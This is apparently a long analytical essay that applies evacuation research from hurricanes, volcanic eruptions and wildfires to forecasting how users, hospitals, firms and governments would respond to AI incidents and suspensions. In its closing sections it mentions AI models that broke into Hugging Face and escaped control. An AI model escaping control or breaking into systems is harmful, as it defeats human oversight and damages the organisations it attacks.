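Suppose that only 20% of people leave and half hear a warning. A correlation of .36 now implies that 34% of the warned people leave and 6% of the others do, a difference of about 29 points. So the same correlation can go with a response rate of 68% or 34% among warned people. A forecaster needs a base rate, an estimate of the share of all people who will leave, to predict the response rate from a correlation.

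Florida's planners start with the base rate. They choose one of five levels of expected evacuation, each of which sets a rate for mobile homes and a rate for other homes in every official evacuation zone. Tanim, Reader and Hu (2023), in *Predicting hurricane evacuation for local neighborhoods across a metropolitan region*, built a more detailed model for the Tampa area. They took odds ratios from an earlier meta-analysis of 33 evacuation models, using only the estimates from real hurricanes because they considered those the most robust. Odds ratios only measure how households differ from one another, so the model also needs a starting probability for the kind of household least likely to leave. Tanim and colleagues tried several values and compared the resulting totals with surveys taken after Hurricane Irma in 2017. For a new storm, they suggest basing this probability on experience with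 similar storms.

Data on people's past behaviour can improve such an estimate. *Constructing Evacuation Evolution Patterns and Decisions Using Mobile Device Location Data* (2021) reconstructs the evacuation decisions of 807,623 smartphone users in Florida during Hurricane Irma. Predictions of those decisions were significantly more accurate when they took into account how many trips people usually took and how wide an area they covered.

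Forecasters can go wrong by assuming that most people will obey an evacuation order. Before Hurricane Sandy reached New York in 2012, the city ordered everyone in Zone A, its most exposed area, to leave. *Evacuation During Hurricane Sandy* (Brown, Parton et al., 2016) cites an earlier finding that 31% of Zone A residents did so. At least 43 people died in the storm. Using the 68% from the worked example, a forecaster would have expected more than twice as many people on the roads and in shelters, and fewer than half as many still at home when the water arrived.

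About six weeks later, city health staff went door to door in badly flooded parts of Brooklyn, the Rockaways and Staten Island and completed 420 interviews, reaching 45% of eligible households. In this sample, 49% had left at some point, but only 24% left before the storm, with 11% leaving during it and 14% afterwards. The share of people counted as responding therefore depends on the deadline used.

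Many of the late departures were probably not responses to the warning. Of the people whose homes suffered extensive damage, 83% left, compared with 30% of those with little or no damage, and Brown and colleagues suggest that some left because their homes had become unlivable. Living on a higher floor seems to have delayed departure. Among those who left, 56% of residents on the first two floors had gone before the storm, compared with 22% of those on the sixth floor or higher. Demographic traits made no detectable difference, as expected from Huang's averages, although a sample of 420 could easily miss a modest effect.

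The survey didn't ask why so few people obeyed. Mixed signals may have contributed. *Joint modeling of evacuation departure and travel times in hurricanes* (2018) notes that local evacuation orders were in force for Sandy although the National Hurricane Center had issued no federal warning. New Yorkers may also be generally unlikely to evacuate when ordered to. When Hurricane Irene approached in 2011, changes in call and text volume suggested only partial compliance in most low-lying areas, according to *Earthquakes, Hurricanes, and Mobile Communication Patterns in the New York Metro Area* (2015).

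For AI incidents, the lack of a base rate is a bigger problem than uncertainty about any correlation. Suppose a regulator finds a dangerous fault in a diagnostic tool, and a forecaster has to estimate how many hospitals will withdraw it within 30 days. The best starting point would be the share of hospitals that withdrew other faulty tools in time, with a wide margin of error. Evacuation rates are a poor substitute because they vary so much between storms and describe households, not hospitals. But if the forecast is meant to help show whether warnings prevent harm, the Sandy figures suggest counting only the hospitals that act before the fault harms their own patients.

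### What people say they would do

Hurricane researchers have often asked people how they would respond to a storm, and the answers differ systematically from what people actually do. This matters for polls that ask how people would react to an AI disaster, which forecasters may turn to because they have little other evidence.

Storm intensity has a pooled correlation of .31 with saying one would leave in hypothetical studies, but .07 with leaving in real storms. For official warnings, the correlation rises from .15 in hypothetical studies to .36 in real storms. In the half-and-half example, 65.5% of people imagining a more intense storm say they would leave, compared with 34.5% of those imagining a weaker one. In real storms, those figures are 53.5% and 46.5%. When the storm is imaginary, 57.5% of people who are warned say they would leave, compared with 42.5% of those who are not. When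 it is real, 68% of people who are warned leave, compared with 32% of those who are not.

One explanation is that people are poor judges of what influences them. In a written scenario, a Category 5 hurricane is obviously worse than a Category 1, and an official warning is just another line of text, whereas a real warning may come with a police car in the street and neighbours packing. People seem to underrate these influences even in hindsight. Huang cites surveys in which only about 10% of coastal residents in the Carolinas said they had relied on the authorities' advice when deciding whether to evacuate. In other surveys, most people said they didn't rely on information from peers.

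Some of the gap could be an artefact, though. A researcher who writes scenarios can compare a weak storm with a very strong one, while the people in a study of one real hurricane have all faced roughly the same storm. When a factor barely varies within a study, its correlation with evacuation will be low, and Huang did not have the data to correct for this. The real-storm figure for warnings is also inflated to the extent that officials warn places where people would have left anyway. The scenario figures rest on few studies, two for intensity and four for warnings.

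Hypothetical questions sometimes give results similar to those from real storms. Living in a risk area correlates with evacuation at .20 in hypothetical studies and .17 in real storms, and expected flood damage correlates at .12 and .13. In the 2016 version, Huang and colleagues found similar effects in both kinds of study for 10 of the 17 factors they could compare, and suggested using laboratory and internet experiments to study how people process warnings. That seems reasonable for learning how people understand a message. *What predicts hurricane evacuation decisions?* used a hypothetical storm in this way, and the best predictors of people's intentions were whether they thought leaving would keep them safe and whether they thought they could get hurt if they stayed.

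Stated intentions may also exaggerate how many people will act. In a South Carolina survey that Huang cites, 75–85% of residents in risk areas and 69% of people living inland said they would leave for a major hurricane. Actual evacuation rates were 36% on the Gulf Coast in 2017 and 31% in Zone A during Sandy. These figures come from different storms, places and populations, so the difference doesn't measure how much people overstate. Measuring that requires questioning the same people twice, as Kang and colleagues did with their 51 residents before and after Hurricane Lili. *Hurricane Threat and Evacuation Intentions* describes a similar attempt, in which researchers telephoned members of an existing panel during a hurricane warning and again after the threat had passed. The sample had 95 people, and the researchers could not reach another 54, who were younger on average.

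The evidence comes from hurricanes, so applying it to AI polls is an inference. A poll that asks people what they would do in an AI disaster will probably overstate the effect of the disaster's severity and understate the effects of being told to act and seeing others act. Suppose 70% of respondents say they would stop using a chatbot after an incident that killed 1,000 people, and 40% say they would after an incident that killed one. The real difference would probably be smaller than 30 points. If the same poll found that an official instruction to stop would make little difference, that result would deserve even less trust.

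The error could well be larger for AI than for hurricanes. People on the Gulf Coast can draw on their memory of hurricanes and evacuation orders when they answer a survey, but almost nobody has received an official instruction to stop using an AI system. However, giving up a chatbot is easier than leaving home, so more people may do what they say they will. A pollster could measure the error by asking a panel now what they would do after a serious AI incident, then asking the same people after the next one what they did.

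## Finding out what keeps people in place

A response rate shows how many people stayed but not their reasons, which planners need to know if they want more people to leave. Many people who stay have understood the warning and concluded that they would lose too much by leaving, so ignorance or stubbornness doesn't explain their choice. The best evidence comes from volcanoes, because an evacuation can last for months and the losses can build up.

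In *Whose reality counts*, Haynes, Barclay and Pidgeon (2008) describe how experts estimate the likelihood of an eruption and how many people it would kill, while residents weigh the danger against what they gain by living with it. Residents therefore tolerate the risk without thinking it acceptable. A scientist and a farmer can agree on the odds of an eruption but disagree about whether the farmer should leave.

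### Three reasons for staying

Some people cannot leave because they have no car and no money for a bus, or because they are disabled and have nobody to help them. A more alarming warning won't help these people, who need transport they can use, such as a bus with a ramp.

Others could leave but would lose too much by going. A farmer whose cows would starve if left behind won't get on the bus, but might leave if offered a truck and a safe pasture for them.

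Other people value the place itself, or the community there. *Migration and Mental Health in the Aftermath of Disaster*, a study of people living around the Indonesian volcano Merapi, uses a Javanese proverb about dignity and land to explain why people return. Paying people's costs may not be enough to move them. *Livelihoods, Wellbeing and the Risk to Life During Volcanic Eruptions* (Barclay et al., 2019) cites cases at Merapi, at Tungurahua in Ecuador and at Manam in Papua New Guinea where people kept using dangerous land after others had rehoused their cattle, found them new fields or built them new settlements.

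All these people may know that they are in danger. *Mapping Hazard Zones, Rapid Warning Communication and Understanding Communities* (Lavigne, Morin and colleagues, 2017) puts a different reason first, which is that some people don't believe the volcano will reach them. Better information could help them, but not people who stay to feed their livestock.

### Merapi, 2010

When Merapi, a volcano above some of the world's most crowded farmland, began to erupt in late October 2010, officials used an evacuation plan based on the fairly small eruptions of the 20th century. Between 3 and 5 November the eruption grew so much that they had to abandon the plan and rapidly widen the danger zones. The eruption eventually displaced almost 400,000 people.

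Mei, Lavigne and colleagues (2013), in *Lessons learned from the 2010 evacuations at Merapi volcano*, analysed 1,969 questionnaires and interviewed community leaders and emergency officials. They consider the evacuation a success that saved many thousands of lives, but found that 50–70% of evacuees went back into the danger zone during the crisis, despite the orders. Distrust doesn't seem to explain this, because trust in the government and the volcanologists was very high. However, the survey measured trust after the eruption, when people already knew the volcanologists had been right.

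Livestock explains more of why people stayed. In *The creatures will protect us*, Donovan and Suharyanto (2011) report on villages where they had lived. Families there owned little land and sold milk and animals, so their cattle were their income and savings. Narti, a villager from Pelemsari, said of the evacuation centre, "I get food but my cow does not." During an earlier eruption in 2006, many villagers had slept in safety and gone home by day to feed their animals. If an eruption is equally likely at any hour, someone who spends four hours a day at home runs a sixth of the risk of someone who never leaves, and saves the whole herd, so it is easy to see why people thought the risk worth taking.

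About 2,800 cattle died in Merapi's 2010 eruption, according to Tempo's *Livestock Evacuation Saves Humans from Impacts of Volcanic Disasters*. Other people had businesses to look after. In The Jakarta Post's *Merapi evacuees return a wasteland* (2010), an evacuee named Darto, who went home before officials lowered the alert, asked who else would have repaired his house and food stall. Another evacuee, Sri Agung, waited for the announcement but complained that he had been finding his own supplies since the evacuation began.

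Trust in one man also kept people on the mountain. The Sultan of Yogyakarta had appointed Mbah Maridjan as Merapi's gatekeeper, to hold ceremonies for the creatures said to live at the summit. According to Inside Indonesia's *In the face of disaster, communities in the shadow of the volcano*, villagers believed he had saved them from a major eruption in 2006. In October 2010 he ignored the Sultan's call to leave. A pyroclastic flow, a fast avalanche of hot gas and rock, then killed 35 people in his village, including him. Lavigne and colleagues note that he had suggested others should not follow his example, but some evidently did.

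Donovan and Suharyanto doubted that villagers were risking death for their beliefs alone, and pointed to their cattle as another reason they stayed. Because the villagers had both, nobody can say how many would have left if they had had only one.

Most of the people who died at Merapi were outside the exclusion zone, so they had not defied an order to keep out. Barclay and colleagues list 368 deaths for November alone and place about 240 of them outside the zone. Counts of the dead vary, from 341 in USGS's *Thousands were saved by accurate eruption forecasts of Mount Merapi* to 386 in *The importance of communication in hazard zone areas* (Andreastuti, Subandriyo and colleagues, 2015). In Bronggang, 13.5 km from the summit, 53 people died because they resisted evacuation or left late. The hazard map left out several areas that the flows reached. Merapi is therefore strong evidence that people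 go back for their livelihoods, but weaker evidence that they die because they go back.

### Montserrat, 1997

On Montserrat, a British territory in the Caribbean, more of the deaths were connected to work. The Soufrière Hills volcano began erupting in July 1995. By June 1997 the authorities had closed much of the south, where the best farmland was, and many displaced people were living in churches, schools and temporary buildings in the north. Just before 1 p.m. on 25 June, a series of pyroclastic flows began moving down the volcano. The whole series occurred within about 25 minutes, according to the Montserrat Volcano Observatory's *Pyroclastic Flow Activity on 25 June 1997*. The flows killed 19 people. About 80 people had been inside the exclusion zone that day, according to Loughlin, Baxter and colleagues in *Eyewitness accounts of the 25 June 1997 pyroclastic flows and surges*.

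An inquest jury considered 18 of the deaths. *Premier Donaldson Romeo Releases 2005 Letter* (Romeo, 2018) reproduces its verdicts on 11 people, seven of them farmers aged between 41 and 73. The jury found that the failure of the British and local authorities to give displaced farmers land in the safe area contributed to all seven farmers' deaths. Barclay and colleagues put the total number of such deaths at nine. One of the seven, Benjamin Brown, aged 71, had tried a public shelter and refused to go back. The jury described the shelters as overcrowded and insanitary, with no privacy, and said that many people preferred to risk an eruption at home. Barclay and colleagues quote an account of pit latrines meant to last two days that stayed in use for more than two years.

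The official response was inconsistent. A community services employee told Barclay and colleagues about men who arrived with carrots a foot and a half long, grown in the exclusion zone. The government agreed to buy some of the crops to give the farmers an income and improve the food in the shelters. This was humane, but it also paid farmers for working in a place they were supposed to avoid.

The airport also stayed open. The scientists had told the government on 9 June that people there might get as little as a minute and a half of warning, or possibly none. The jury found that keeping the airport open had contributed to four deaths, including those of a three-month-old boy and his mother. So households were not the only ones who carried on because stopping would be expensive. Discover Montserrat's *Premier Meade Summarises Key Lessons Montserrat Learned from Lives Lost* (2025) reports that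 when a member of parliament asked in 2025 what the government had learned, the premier included shelters in the north and control of access to dangerous areas among the lessons.

A farmer could judge correctly what the carrots were worth and still underestimate the danger from the volcano. Loughlin and colleagues found that many people in the zone had become overconfident because they were used to flows that reached a little further each time but kept to the valleys. Many planned to escape once they saw or heard the volcano become more active, but on 25 June there was no such sign.

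The two judgements may be connected. Haynes and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people think a choice is less risky when they expect to gain more from it. If that was true here, the farmers who most needed the crop would also have been the most inclined to think the fields were safe.

### Going back during a long evacuation

To see how common this is, Barclay and colleagues examined volcanic events between 1985 and 2015 in which flows, ash or other direct effects of an eruption killed at least five people. The events caused 1,282 deaths and displaced about 1.17 million people, or more than 900 people for each death. In 35% of the events there had been no time, or no system, to issue a warning. But 63% of the deaths came more than a week after the eruption began, and over 44% of those involved people who had returned to an established danger zone. (The article gives the 63%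 as a share of deaths in one place and of fatal incidents in another.)

More than 969 of the dead fall into a category called "livelihood", compared with 88 engaged in recreation, 21 working for the media and 9 scientists. The livelihood category covers both people who stayed or returned to look after property and people who did so out of attachment to the place. Where there was no exclusion zone, it just records what people were doing when they died. The figure therefore doesn't show whether people stayed or returned because of what they would lose by leaving or because they loved their home.

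Barclay and colleagues drew on 16 interviews and a 70-person workshop about Montserrat; 46 individual interviews, 5 group interviews and a survey of 400 households on St Vincent; and 67 interviews and a survey of 411 households around Tungurahua. At all three volcanoes, people's strongest reason for returning to danger was to protect property and limit lost income. Attachment to home and bad shelters added to the pressure to return.

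During the 1979 eruption on St Vincent, officials told people to turn their animals loose before they left. The animals ate crops that ash had already damaged, and many died or were stolen. Evacuees, who spent up to six months in shelters, made day trips home to protect what was left. Some of these accounts date from 2014, so the details may be unreliable.

The 1999 evacuation around the volcano Tungurahua included the tourist town of Baños. The eruption did not grow as scientists had feared, and within three months evacuees were protesting about lost income and poor shelters. Some confronted the guards around the evacuated zone. The authorities let people return in January 2000, and many have lived beside the active volcano since.

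Barclay and colleagues estimate that large parts of a population will put safety first for hours or days, whereas most volcanic eruptions last between one and six months. After getting people out, planners therefore also need to make sure they can afford to stay away.

### Why cost can matter and still not predict who leaves

People who stayed often mention what they stood to lose by leaving. At Kelut, another Javanese volcano, 77% of people in a village near the crater ignored the government's warning in 2007. Lavigne and colleagues describe residents who closed their shutters, turned off the lights and hid at home. Almost two-thirds of those interviewed thought it was dangerous to leave their houses and possessions, and said they feared looters.

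Hurricane research seems to contradict this. The few studies that measured evacuation expense found no clear correlation between it and leaving.

One explanation is that travel expenses differ from the loss of livestock or land. Hurricane evacuees mostly pay for petrol, food and a few nights in a motel. Narti stood to lose her cow, and the Montserrat farmers had already lost their land. A family that can afford the travel may still be ruined by losses like these, especially if the evacuation lasts for months.

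Expense could also keep a minority of households from leaving without showing up in a survey of all households. Suppose expense is a serious obstacle for 5% of households, and 20% of those leave, compared with 50% of the rest. The correlation between facing the obstacle and leaving is then only about −.13. A survey of 200 households would include about ten facing the obstacle and could easily miss this correlation, even though expense would have cut those households' chance of leaving by more than half.

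People who mean to leave are more likely to find out what a motel costs. If they report higher expected expenses than neighbours who never considered going, the data would understate how much cost deters people from leaving.

The explanations people give may be partly excuses, too. Researchers often ask people why they stayed without asking whether neighbours with as many animals left. It may be easier to tell an interviewer that you couldn't abandon the cows than that you thought the scientists were wrong. But at Merapi most evacuees left and then went back, as one would expect if the losses from being away grow with time. A better test would compare households with and without cattle under the same evacuation order. Until somebody does that, a planner should expect the cost of the journey to matter to a few households, and the loss of a livelihood to matter to many more as the weeks pass.

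### What people would lose if an AI model were suspended

People who depend on an AI system for income, work or a service are in a similar position to farmers on a volcano's slope. The volcano cases suggest asking what each group affected by a suspension would lose, who would bear the loss, and how long the group could manage without the system. On Montserrat, farmers lost their crops and land, bore most of that loss themselves, and had shelters fit for only a short stay. Some evacuees also bore the cost of leaving when Mount Agung threatened Bali in 2017. Syahbana and colleagues report that these evacuees felt they had to sell their livestock at a loss.

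The answers below are judgements about a suspension of one widely used AI model, not measurements.

| Group | What it loses by stopping | Who pays | How long it can hold out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual chatbot users | Some convenience | The users, but very little | Indefinitely |
| Small firms whose product runs on that model | Most of their income | The firms, unless someone compensates them | Until their savings run out, perhaps weeks |
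| Hospitals that use it to read scans | Speed, and perhaps accuracy | Patients, through longer waits, and the hospital | Months if staff can still do the work unaided, days if they can't |
| Disabled people who use it to read or communicate | Independence | The users themselves | Hours or days without a substitute |
| People attached to an AI companion | Something they may consider a relationship | The users themselves | Hard to say, since money doesn't replace it |
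| The developer | Revenue, and ground to its rivals | Its investors and staff | Longer if its rivals stop too |

Small firms tied to one model, disabled people without a substitute, and hospitals whose staff can no longer read scans unaided would probably lose the most. Their reasons for staying differ. The hospital resembles the household without a car, and the small firm resembles the farmer. Someone attached to an AI companion may turn down a good replacement, as some villagers turned down new land.

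The number of people who use AI is a poor measure of how hard it would be for them to stop. Nearly all of ChatGPT's first 100 million users could have given it up easily, because they had managed without it two months earlier. A planner would learn more by asking what share of a firm's income depends on a model, or how long a hospital ward could run without one.

What keeps people in place will change over time. Barclay and colleagues found that people near volcanoes who had gained more possessions and new sources of income were more determined to stay and protect them. If AI follows the same course, each year that firms reorganise their work around a model will make a suspension harder to maintain, even if the danger is no greater.

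Planners should also expect an equivalent of the daytime visit. A hospital might formally suspend a tool while its doctors, facing a queue of patients, quietly use a similar one on their own phones. Official figures would show full compliance, but part of the risk would remain, and the hospital's usual checks wouldn't cover what the doctors were doing.

The Merapi villages have since improved their arrangements by pairing each village in the danger zone with a partner in a safe area, so families know beforehand where they will go. Kompas' *Camaraderie Village Harmony in Merapi* (2020) reported that residents had prepared 14 evacuation sites and places for 1,200 livestock. Similarly, a hospital could choose a substitute for its diagnostic tool in advance and practise using it, so that it could manage without the tool for longer before anyone had to discuss compensation. The substitute has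 to be good enough for long use, though. ReliefWeb carried a report on farmers who had moved to new homes after the 2010 eruption and still had no work. One neighbour was glad to be further from the danger, but a former dairy farmer said six months after moving in that there had been more to do on the mountain.

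## Predicting the delay between warning and action

Even people who are able to leave and intend to rarely do so immediately. Wildfires are the best guide to the delay between warning and action, because a fire can arrive before a family has decided what to do and packed.

### What people do before they leave

Suppose a woman in a Colorado suburb gets an evacuation order on her phone at noon. She doubts it because she thinks of wildfires as a mountain hazard, so she rings a neighbour and goes outside to look for smoke. When she sees some, she accepts that the order applies to her. She then fetches her son from school, packs and drives off. The National Academies define milling as only the time before she decides to leave, so fetching her son and packing add a further delay.

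The Marshall fire of 30 December 2021 reached suburbs in Boulder County and was burning buildings less than an hour after it was detected. It destroyed 1,084 homes and killed two people. Forrister, Kuligowski and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Risk Perception, Evacuation Decision and Delay Time*, surveyed 191 people from the area about five months later. Of these, 69% had evacuated. On average, evacuees left 137 minutes after first learning of the fire, and preparation after deciding to go took 64 minutes. The delays had a standard deviation of 263 minutes, so a few very slow departures probably raised the average above the typical household's delay.

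Evacuees who had previously suffered fire damage left about 130 minutes sooner than others, after adjustment for other differences. Having children at home added about two hours to the delay, although that estimate is uncertain. The danger people felt they were in when they decided had no detectable effect on how fast they left or whether they left at all. Forrister and colleagues suggest that some people left because someone they trusted told them to, before they felt much fear.

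People who learned of the fire later also took less time to leave once they knew. For each minute later that they heard, their delay was about 0.7 minutes shorter, so someone who heard an hour after a neighbour left only about 17 minutes after them. Part of this may be an artefact, since anyone who wrongly remembers hearing early will appear to have delayed longer. But the National Academies report the same pattern in hurricanes, where people move faster as landfall approaches, and they cite research that puts the best lead time for a tornado warning at 15 to just over 30 minutes. With more notice than that, people are less likely to act promptly. An earlier warning therefore brings action forward by less than the extra notice it gives.

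### Late orders in west Altadena

The Eaton fire started above Altadena, near Los Angeles, at 6:18 p.m. on 7 January 2025. The first evacuation orders went out at 7:26 p.m., according to McChrystal Group, consultants who reviewed the alerts for the county. Residents west of Lake Avenue, which divides the town, got no order until 3:25 a.m. All 17 Eaton fire deaths counted in *Wildfire Evacuation Analysis Using Facebook Data* (Jiang, Lovreglio and colleagues, 2026) occurred west of the avenue.

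Jiang and colleagues compared the number of Facebook users in each square of about 2.4 km with the usual number there. In east Altadena, people began leaving soon after the evening order. In the west, some left before any order, but departures rose mainly after 3:25 a.m. and peaked between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. Across the two big Los Angeles fires of that week, late or night-time orders were associated with lower compliance and longer delays. The data come in eight-hour blocks, which are too coarse to show when a household left, and they can't separate the effect of a late order from the effect of darkness. In 2018 the National Academies knew of no study that settled whether people respond more slowly at night.

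Officials and their critics disagree about whether the evacuation order was late. An outside review described in the Los Angeles County Fire Department's *County of Los Angeles Fire Department Releases Independent Investigation Findings* (2026) concluded that it was not, because the main fire front did not cross Lake Avenue until about 5:13 a.m. The Los Angeles Times' *Report finds no failures in Altadena fire evacuations* (2026) challenges this conclusion because at least two western zones got no order until 5:43 a.m.

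An evacuation order that precedes the fire can still come too late. The 108 minutes between 3:25 and 5:13 were shorter than the average delay in the Marshall fire. Many households would have been quicker than that average, but these had to wake up first, some of them during a power cut. Wind-blown embers had also set fire to a building west of the avenue by 12:55 a.m. Anyone who checked social media that night might have seen the phrase "The fire is moving east", which had been true earlier in the evening and which McChrystal Group blame for some residents' complacency.

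### Waiting to see on Black Saturday

For years, fire agencies in the Australian state of Victoria told residents to "Prepare, Stay and Defend or Leave Early", a policy meant to prevent people from fleeing at the last minute. Bushfire CRC's *100 years of 'stay or go'* cites a study of the civilians who died in Victoria's 1983 fires. Most had either fled as the fire arrived or been unable to carry out a safe plan.

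On 7 February 2009, known as Black Saturday, fires killed 173 people in Victoria. *Review of fatalities in the February 7, 2009, bushfires* (Handmer, O'Neil and Killalea, 2010) examined how they died and what they had intended to do. Few died on the road. In *Most fire victims failed to prepare* and a companion article, the journalist Kissane reports that 14% were fleeing and 69% were sheltering in houses, sheds or bunkers. Of the dead, 34% had meant to stay and defend, 16% to leave, and 26% to wait and see.

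The policy had no advice for that last group. The Victorian Bushfires Royal Commission's *Final Report* (2010) found that many people leave only when something prompts them, such as a fire in their area or a person telling them to go. Waiting is appealing because most fires miss most houses, and people who wait keep the chance of saving both home and family. But the prompt may come too late for them to leave safely. According to CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, people who have waited that long are left with a late escape, a defence they can't sustain, or shelter in an unsafe building.

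Staying did save houses. *Household preparedness and responses to the Black Saturday bushfires* (2013), a postal survey of 1,314 households, found that 53% had stayed to defend. Of the defended houses, 77% survived, compared with 44% of those left unattended. The difference probably overstates the effect of defending, because people are more likely to stay where the fire looks manageable. The survey also couldn't reach households in which everyone died.

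The Commission kept the policy's central ideas but attached conditions. It held that leaving early was the safest choice, and that defending was sound only in a less severe fire, at a well-prepared house with at least two fit and determined adults. Nearly half of the dead had been under 12, over 70, ill or disabled. The Commission also wanted shelters, refuges and assisted evacuation for people whose first plan failed. The state government, which had already begun to revise its advice, was reluctant because it feared that a fallback would discourage people from leaving early. The Commission replied that people would keep waiting anyway, and it seems to have been right. *Ten years after the Black Saturday fires* (Whittaker, 2019) reviewed the research and found that, after the policy changed, people were still leaving at the last moment and were still committed to defending even on the worst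 days.

### What shortens the delay

A direct order seems to reduce waiting more than advice does. PreventionWeb, a disaster-risk website, summarises a survey of 759 people in three American counties. A voluntary evacuation order was associated with 60% lower odds that someone would wait and see rather than leave early, and a mandatory order with 96% lower odds. If half of these people would otherwise have waited, those figures imply that 29% would wait under a voluntary order and 4% under a mandatory one. But the figures come from questionnaire answers, and an order before Hurricane Dorian raised actual departures by only about 8 percentage points.

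The wording of a warning also matters. Bean, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Testing of Imminent Threat Public Messages for Mobile Devices*, showed phone alerts about imaginary disasters to 2,012 people online and 155 in a laboratory. In one experiment, some participants read a long message that included its source, a description of the hazard, the place, the time, and instructions on what to do. Others read the same message without one of these five elements.

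Removing the instruction weakened the warning most. The share of participants who scored above the midpoint for understanding what to do fell from 52% with the full message to 17% without the instruction, and the share strongly inclined to check further before acting rose from 46% to 66%. Removing the description of the hazard cut the share who understood the risk well from 55% to 33%. Removing the source, the place or the time had little clear effect.

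But place and time did matter in a real flood, according to Bean and colleagues' survey of Boulder residents after the 2013 flood there. The more people had heard about when the water would come, the sooner they began to avoid flood-prone areas. More than a quarter of those who got a phone alert thought it wasn't meant for them, although it referred to "this area". In the experiments, a map made people more likely to feel that the threat concerned them, but only if it marked their own position.

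In interviews about a radiological alert, no single source convinced everyone. Most people in Denver found short messages from the local police more believable than ones from the federal government, but one man asked of the police, "What in the world do they know about radiological warnings that I don't?" Bean and colleagues cite older research that favours naming several sources together.

Longer messages also work better than short ones. Bean and colleagues compared alerts of 90, 140 and 1,380 characters, and the longest did most to help people understand the threat and reduce their wish to check it. Wood, Mileti and colleagues (2018) likewise found in *Milling and Public Warnings* that longer messages made people less inclined to seek confirmation. In both studies, people stated their intentions while sitting safely at a screen. The National Academies mention other research in which people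 under stress read only a few words of an alert, so the instruction should probably come near the beginning. American phone alerts can now contain up to 360 characters, up from 90.

People can warn each other. In the Marshall fire survey, 56% of respondents had heard from someone they knew, often face to face. According to the National Academies, seeing neighbours leave makes people both more likely to leave and quicker to do so, because it confirms the threat and shows what to do about it. The effect can extend to people who have received no official notice. *Estimating Wildfire Evacuation Decision and Departure Timing Using Large-Scale GPS Data* used phone records from the 2019 Kincade fire in Sonoma County, California, and found that more than half of the evacuees had either left before any official notice or lived outside the zones where officials had issued one. Neighbours who stay presumably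 slow people down in the same way.

Some of the delay arises before anyone hears a warning. During the Marshall fire, officials spent valuable time drawing evacuation zones, according to KUNC's *After the Marshall Fire Boulder County makes changes* (2022). The county has since drawn them in advance.

Frightening people is a less reliable method. Bean and colleagues cite a 2000 meta-analysis in which strong appeals to fear persuaded people more than weak ones did, and changed behaviour most when the message also convinced people that they could do something effective. In the Boulder flood, however, people's fear was unrelated to how soon they acted. These findings could both be true if fear mainly helps to get people's attention. After that, people need something to do, and if they see nothing they can do, a more frightening message gives them a reason to worry or to stop listening. Warnings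 that AI might kill everyone have this problem because ordinary readers can do nothing comparable to evacuating, whereas people warned about a faulty medical chatbot can stop using it.

### AI incidents without smoke

Most AI incidents give the public no visible sign of danger, as smoke does in a fire. A chatbot that has leaked its users' conversations still answers questions as usual. When people notice harm, such as a power cut, they can't see whether AI caused it, and the first accounts may conflict. Establishing the cause can take days. When models broke into Hugging Face, the company did not know at first whose they were.

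People can act without seeing signs of danger if they have warnings and memories of earlier disasters. According to Sonoma County (2023), the Kincade fire destroyed 374 structures and officials evacuated more than 186,000 people, yet nobody died. In a survey that Forrister and colleagues summarise, 80% of respondents left, although only 13% had seen signs of the fire before they decided. They had received warnings through many channels and remembered the fires of 2017. In a 2016 fire at Gatlinburg, Tennessee, fewer than 20% of respondents got an official warning, and most of those who left did so because they saw or smelled the fire. After an AI incident, the public will usually have neither signs of danger nor memories of earlier incidents, so whether people act will depend almost entirely on the warning.

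If people can't see an AI incident for themselves, they will wait to hear from someone who knows more. The following predictions are inferred from how households behave in fires, and nobody has tested them on AI incidents.

Most users will keep using the product until the developer switches it off or their employer tells them to stop. A few will stop earlier, mainly people whom an AI system has already harmed. Some users will probably ask the chatbot itself whether the warning is true.

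Firms and hospitals will wait for the developer to confirm the fault, and will watch what similar institutions do. Once one prominent hospital publicly stops using a tool, others will probably follow within days. If each waits for another to go first, they may all keep using it for weeks.

Governments will wait for the developer too, because it holds the records of what its model did. They will also wait for each other if the remedy would put their own companies at a disadvantage.

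Of an AI tool's developer, its regulator and a hospital that uses it, only the developer can see direct evidence of an incident, so its delay adds to theirs. Suppose the developer takes four days to establish the cause, the regulator then takes three to issue a warning, and the hospital takes two to act. The hospital then stops using the tool on day nine. If the regulator had issued a provisional instruction on day one, the hospital could have stopped on day three.

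A regulator can often act without knowing the cause of an incident. Officials don't wait to learn how a fire started before ordering an evacuation. If a scan-reading tool starts missing tumours, a hospital can go back to human readers whether the fault lies in the model or in a botched update. Acting before the cause is known works less well for a cyberattack of unknown origin, because the regulator might suspend the wrong model, which would protect nobody.

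AI incidents also tend to lack a deadline. A family that waits to see the flames will eventually see them or hear that the fire is out, but a hospital waiting for certainty about a model may never get it. An instruction therefore needs a deadline, even an arbitrary one. It also needs something that serves the purpose of a map marking the reader's position, such as a list of the hospital's own systems that run on the model. Otherwise many recipients will assume, as people did in Boulder, that the message is for somebody else.

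People could act sooner than these predictions suggest. Radiation is also invisible, yet the National Academies report that people respond rapidly to nuclear and chemical accidents because they dread contamination. The 140,000 people who left the area around Three Mile Island did so without needing to see any sign of danger. An AI incident could cause the same dread, particularly if it involved a pathogen. That dread seems less likely if the incident involves a product that people have used every day without harm.

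### Answering AI attacks with AI defence

The closest AI counterpart to "stay and defend" is to use more AI to counter AI-assisted attacks, as the companies that formed an alliance after the Hugging Face breach propose.

One argument for staying to defend is that the target often can't leave. A water utility that gives up its own AI tools is still exposed to attackers who keep theirs. It could disconnect its control systems from the internet, but staying disconnected indefinitely would have drawbacks. The Black Saturday bushfires also offer some support, since houses did better when someone was there to defend them. Using AI to find a flaw before an attacker does is like removing fuel before a fire arrives.

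The case against defending in place starts from the conditions the Royal Commission attached to it. Defence suited ordinary fires but failed in the worst ones, and few people could tell beforehand which they would face. It also needed fit defenders. A large bank has a security team that can run AI defences around the clock, while a rural clinic may have one technician, which puts it closer to an elderly couple with a garden hose. People who are defending also tend to leave too late. Similarly, a company that trusts its defences may keep a compromised system running for hours after it should have shut it down.

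Another objection is that defensive AI, unlike the water used on a bushfire, could add to the danger. A model built to defend networks has skills that an attacker could use, and it could itself escape control, as the models that broke into Hugging Face did. If defenders can manage with existing models, a country could strengthen its defences and still limit the development of more capable AI. The objection is more serious if each round of attacks requires a more capable defensive model, because the country would then have a reason to keep building them.

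The bushfire evidence supports AI defence against the kinds of attack that defenders have practised stopping, if they have also decided when to disconnect. It does not support relying on defence against an AI system more capable than anything they have faced. Victoria's government worried that offering refuges would discourage people from leaving early, and good AI defences could similarly weaken the demand for restraint. The Commission's reply applies here too, because utilities and banks will go on defending themselves whatever anyone advises. They therefore need a fallback, such as working manual controls and staff who remember how to use them.

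## Judging what earlier incidents teach the public

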